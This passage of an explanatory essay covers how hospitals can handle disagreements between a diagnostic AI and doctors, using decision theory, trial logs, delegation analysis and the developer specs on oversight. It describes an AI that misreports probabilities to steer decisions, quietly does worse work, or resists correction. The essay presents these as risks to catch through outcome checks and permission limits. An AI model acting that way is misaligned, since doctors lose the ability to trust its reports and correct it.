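Caution about values doesn't always give the lower expected loss. If the AI had agreed to treat when told to assume 0.20, the probabilities would have been 0.74 for error, 0.08 for value divergence and 0.18 for insight. Even with the loss of 20, handling the case as error would then have an expected loss of 3.2, compared with 4.0 for handling it as value divergence.

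Adopting the AI's view takes much stronger evidence. Even with no chance of value divergence, the probability of insight would have to exceed 0.64 before adoption had a lower expected loss than treating the case as error. The old X-ray that showed the predicted shadow raised that probability only to 0.59. Doctors could still accept the AI's reading for that one patient, because a wrong decision about one patient does far less harm than a wrong change in policy.

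The doctors can also combine responses by correcting the AI's facts while keeping the limits in place. This avoids most of the harm in the worst cell. That harm comes from lifting the limits when disagreements become rarer. The hospital should instead lift them only when the AI's decisions match the doctors' ratio on patients with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.25.

### Trials, delays and records

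A reversible option sometimes resolves the disagreement without anyone having to identify its cause. Suppose the doctors can start antibiotics now and stop them if a test comes back negative, which cuts the harm of needless treatment from 1 to 0.4. If they count the harm of a missed infection as 9, their threshold for treating falls from 0.10 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 9), or about 0.04. An AI that weighs the harms as they do but puts the probability of infection at 0.05 would now treat. So would an AI that puts the probability at 0.20 but counts a missed infection as 3, because its threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.12.

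OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes similar guidance for its models' actions. The models should favor reversible approaches and keep side effects in proportion to the task, but weigh this against finishing quickly and well. Some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon or ending a dying patient's treatment, have no reversible version. For these, commanders or doctors need stronger evidence before they depart from their usual practice.

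If no such option exists, the hospital can keep the experts' decision while it tests the AI. The AI records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. The doctors order a confirmatory test for every disputed patient before treatment starts, so that treatment doesn't affect the result.

Checking which estimate is right need not take long. Suppose the AI puts the probability for such patients at 0.05 and the doctors put it at 0.20. Among 50 patients, the AI's estimate implies two or three cases and the doctors' estimate implies ten. If the doctors agree in advance that five or fewer cases will favor the AI's estimate and six or more will favor their own, the result will mislead them less than 5% of the time, whichever estimate is right. They should also set an end date, because keeping the current practice harms patients if the AI has found something the doctors missed.

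A log of disagreements can reveal patterns that no single case shows. Each entry should include both sides' probabilities and decisions, what each side was told, the cause the reviewers assigned, and the outcome if it becomes known. If the AI's refusals cluster among patients with old lung scars, it probably has a specific belief about scars, which outcomes can confirm or refute. If they cluster at probabilities between 0.10 and 0.25 for chest, urinary and skin infections alike, it is more likely that the AI uses a different ratio from the experts.

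The direction of the disagreements also matters. If each were equally likely to go either way, 12 in a row would go the same way only about once in 2,000 times. A one-sided record could still come from a reasoning error, such as underestimating every patient's risk, so the reviewers need to compare the AI's stated probabilities with outcomes. They should also log a random sample of agreements, because an AI can agree with the doctors by copying them.

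### Delegating to an AI with different values

It can be reasonable to delegate a decision to an agent whose values differ from your own. For example, people hire financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when delegation is reasonable for someone unsure of both the agent's values and its competence. The analysis considers the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning which actions and problems are open to it.

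Handing over *every* decision is extremely demanding. Even if the two sides share all their values, the person must have what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* too:

$$E_{\text{person}}[X \mid E_{\text{agent}}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

If their values may differ, she must also agree with the agent's preferences between actions once she knows what it believes and values. In practice this requires near-perfect alignment.

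Handing over *one kind* of decision is much easier to justify. The person estimates the losses from the agent's wrong decisions and from her own, judging both by her own standards, and compares them. In one example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she never does. Unlike Alice, Bob is averse to risk, but he knows one amount that isn't in the box. Letting him decide earns her about $23 on average.

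Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges $50, but their score for Bob leaves out the fee. With the fee included, she would do better to leave the box shut. Delegating is still the better choice for any fee below about $23, but the mistake shows how easy it is to overlook the cost of a misaligned agent.

The same comparison works for pneumonia. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, the doctors caused 420 units of harm by their own weights, and their accuracy, *d′*, was 1.81. An AI with a 3-to-1 ratio and the same accuracy caused about 554 units by the doctors' weights. If the bell-curve assumption holds, an AI with that ratio would cause as much harm as the doctors at a *d′* of about 2.1. At 2.4, it would cause only about 327 units, so by their own standards the doctors should prefer its decisions to their own, despite the different ratio.

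That result covers only patients like these and two possible actions, and it can reverse if the AI has greater reach. If the AI could also discharge patients or allocate beds, its ratio would affect decisions that the comparison did not include. Herrmann and colleagues likewise note that greater reach can lead to much better or much worse options.

### Letting the AI supply probabilities while people set the costs

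The hospital can use the AI's accuracy without accepting its ratio. If the AI with a *d′* of 2.4 supplies only probabilities, and the doctors apply their own threshold of 0.10, the harm falls from 327 to about 267.

In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether an AI learns better when its training includes the doctors' weights. They trained a neural network in two ways. In one, the training penalty counted pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other cases. In the other, it counted all cases equally, and the researchers adjusted the predictions for the 99-to-1 weighting afterwards.

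The second method performed better even by the weighted standard. Its average loss on new images was 0.749, 7% lower than the 0.805 for the network trained on the weights. It did better at every stage of training and in all five runs. By the same 99-to-1 weights, the value of the resulting diagnoses was about 6% higher.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that the training penalty does. It influences how the network *chooses* an answer, which the weights get right, and how much it gains by *learning* to tell patients apart. If *q* is the real probability of pneumonia, the best output for a network with only two possible answers and a 99-to-1 penalty is

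$$\hat p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

A patient with a probability of 0.20 should get an output of 0.96, and one with a probability of 0.50 should get 0.99. These outputs are nearly the same, so the network gains little from learning to tell those patients apart. Reading the 0.96 as a belief would also be badly misleading, because it combines a probability of 0.20 with somebody's view of how bad a miss is.

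But for two of the other three lung and heart conditions tested, the two methods led to equally good final diagnoses on average. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training might be better when the early learning is very easy. A ratio of 99 to 1 is also far more extreme than the doctors' 9 to 1, and the networks classified images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a language model that gives medical advice.

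Regardless of that result, keeping the jobs separate also lets doctors and patients see, dispute and change the ratio without retraining anything. The doctors should leave the ratio out when they ask for a probability, because models have changed their estimates when told about the costs.

The arrangement fails if the AI's different aims influence the probability it reports. An AI that reported 0.08 when its actual estimate for a patient was 0.20 would get the decision it preferred while appearing to leave the weights to the doctors. Comparing its reported probabilities with outcomes will catch this if it happens often, but perhaps not if it happens only in a few important cases.

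### What developers ask of a model that disagrees

Anthropic and OpenAI have published instructions for models that disagree with the people overseeing them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) attributes most foreseeable unsafe behavior to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during what the company calls a critical period of AI development.

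Claude may still refuse to take part. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must not secretly do worse work while implying it has done its best. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that Claude can refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic. In the pneumonia case, Claude could say it won't help draft a treatment plan it considers harmful, but it must not secretly draft a poor one.

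OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec adds an oversight principle that no user or developer can override. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), the model must accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. It must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and it should raise any disagreement through legitimate channels. It must also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, so that its behavior in tests is a fair guide to its behavior in use.

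The Spec also covers a model that predicts what people would want after more reflection. The model can point out what they have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. The Japanese report gives the example of a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than refuse or order the cake without comment.

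One criticism of deference is that a model's correct judgment goes unused when the experts are wrong. If a model had correctly doubted compression stockings before the trial but deferred to doctors, they would have kept prescribing them. Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's position as warning people about a foolish decision and then letting them go ahead with it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

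OpenAI replies that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. It says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would end up deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a good answer for disputes about values but a weaker one for disputes about facts, since OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective. For a factual dispute, the better defense is that the model can still state its view and the experts can test it. How much insight is lost then depends on how quickly they test it.

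These instructions also work only if training has made the model follow them, and training may have failed in a model whose values have diverged. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance with earlier versions of the Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those scores cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't measure how often a model would resist correction. A hospital should therefore enforce its limits through the AI's permissions, so that they hold even if the AI would not follow them on its own.
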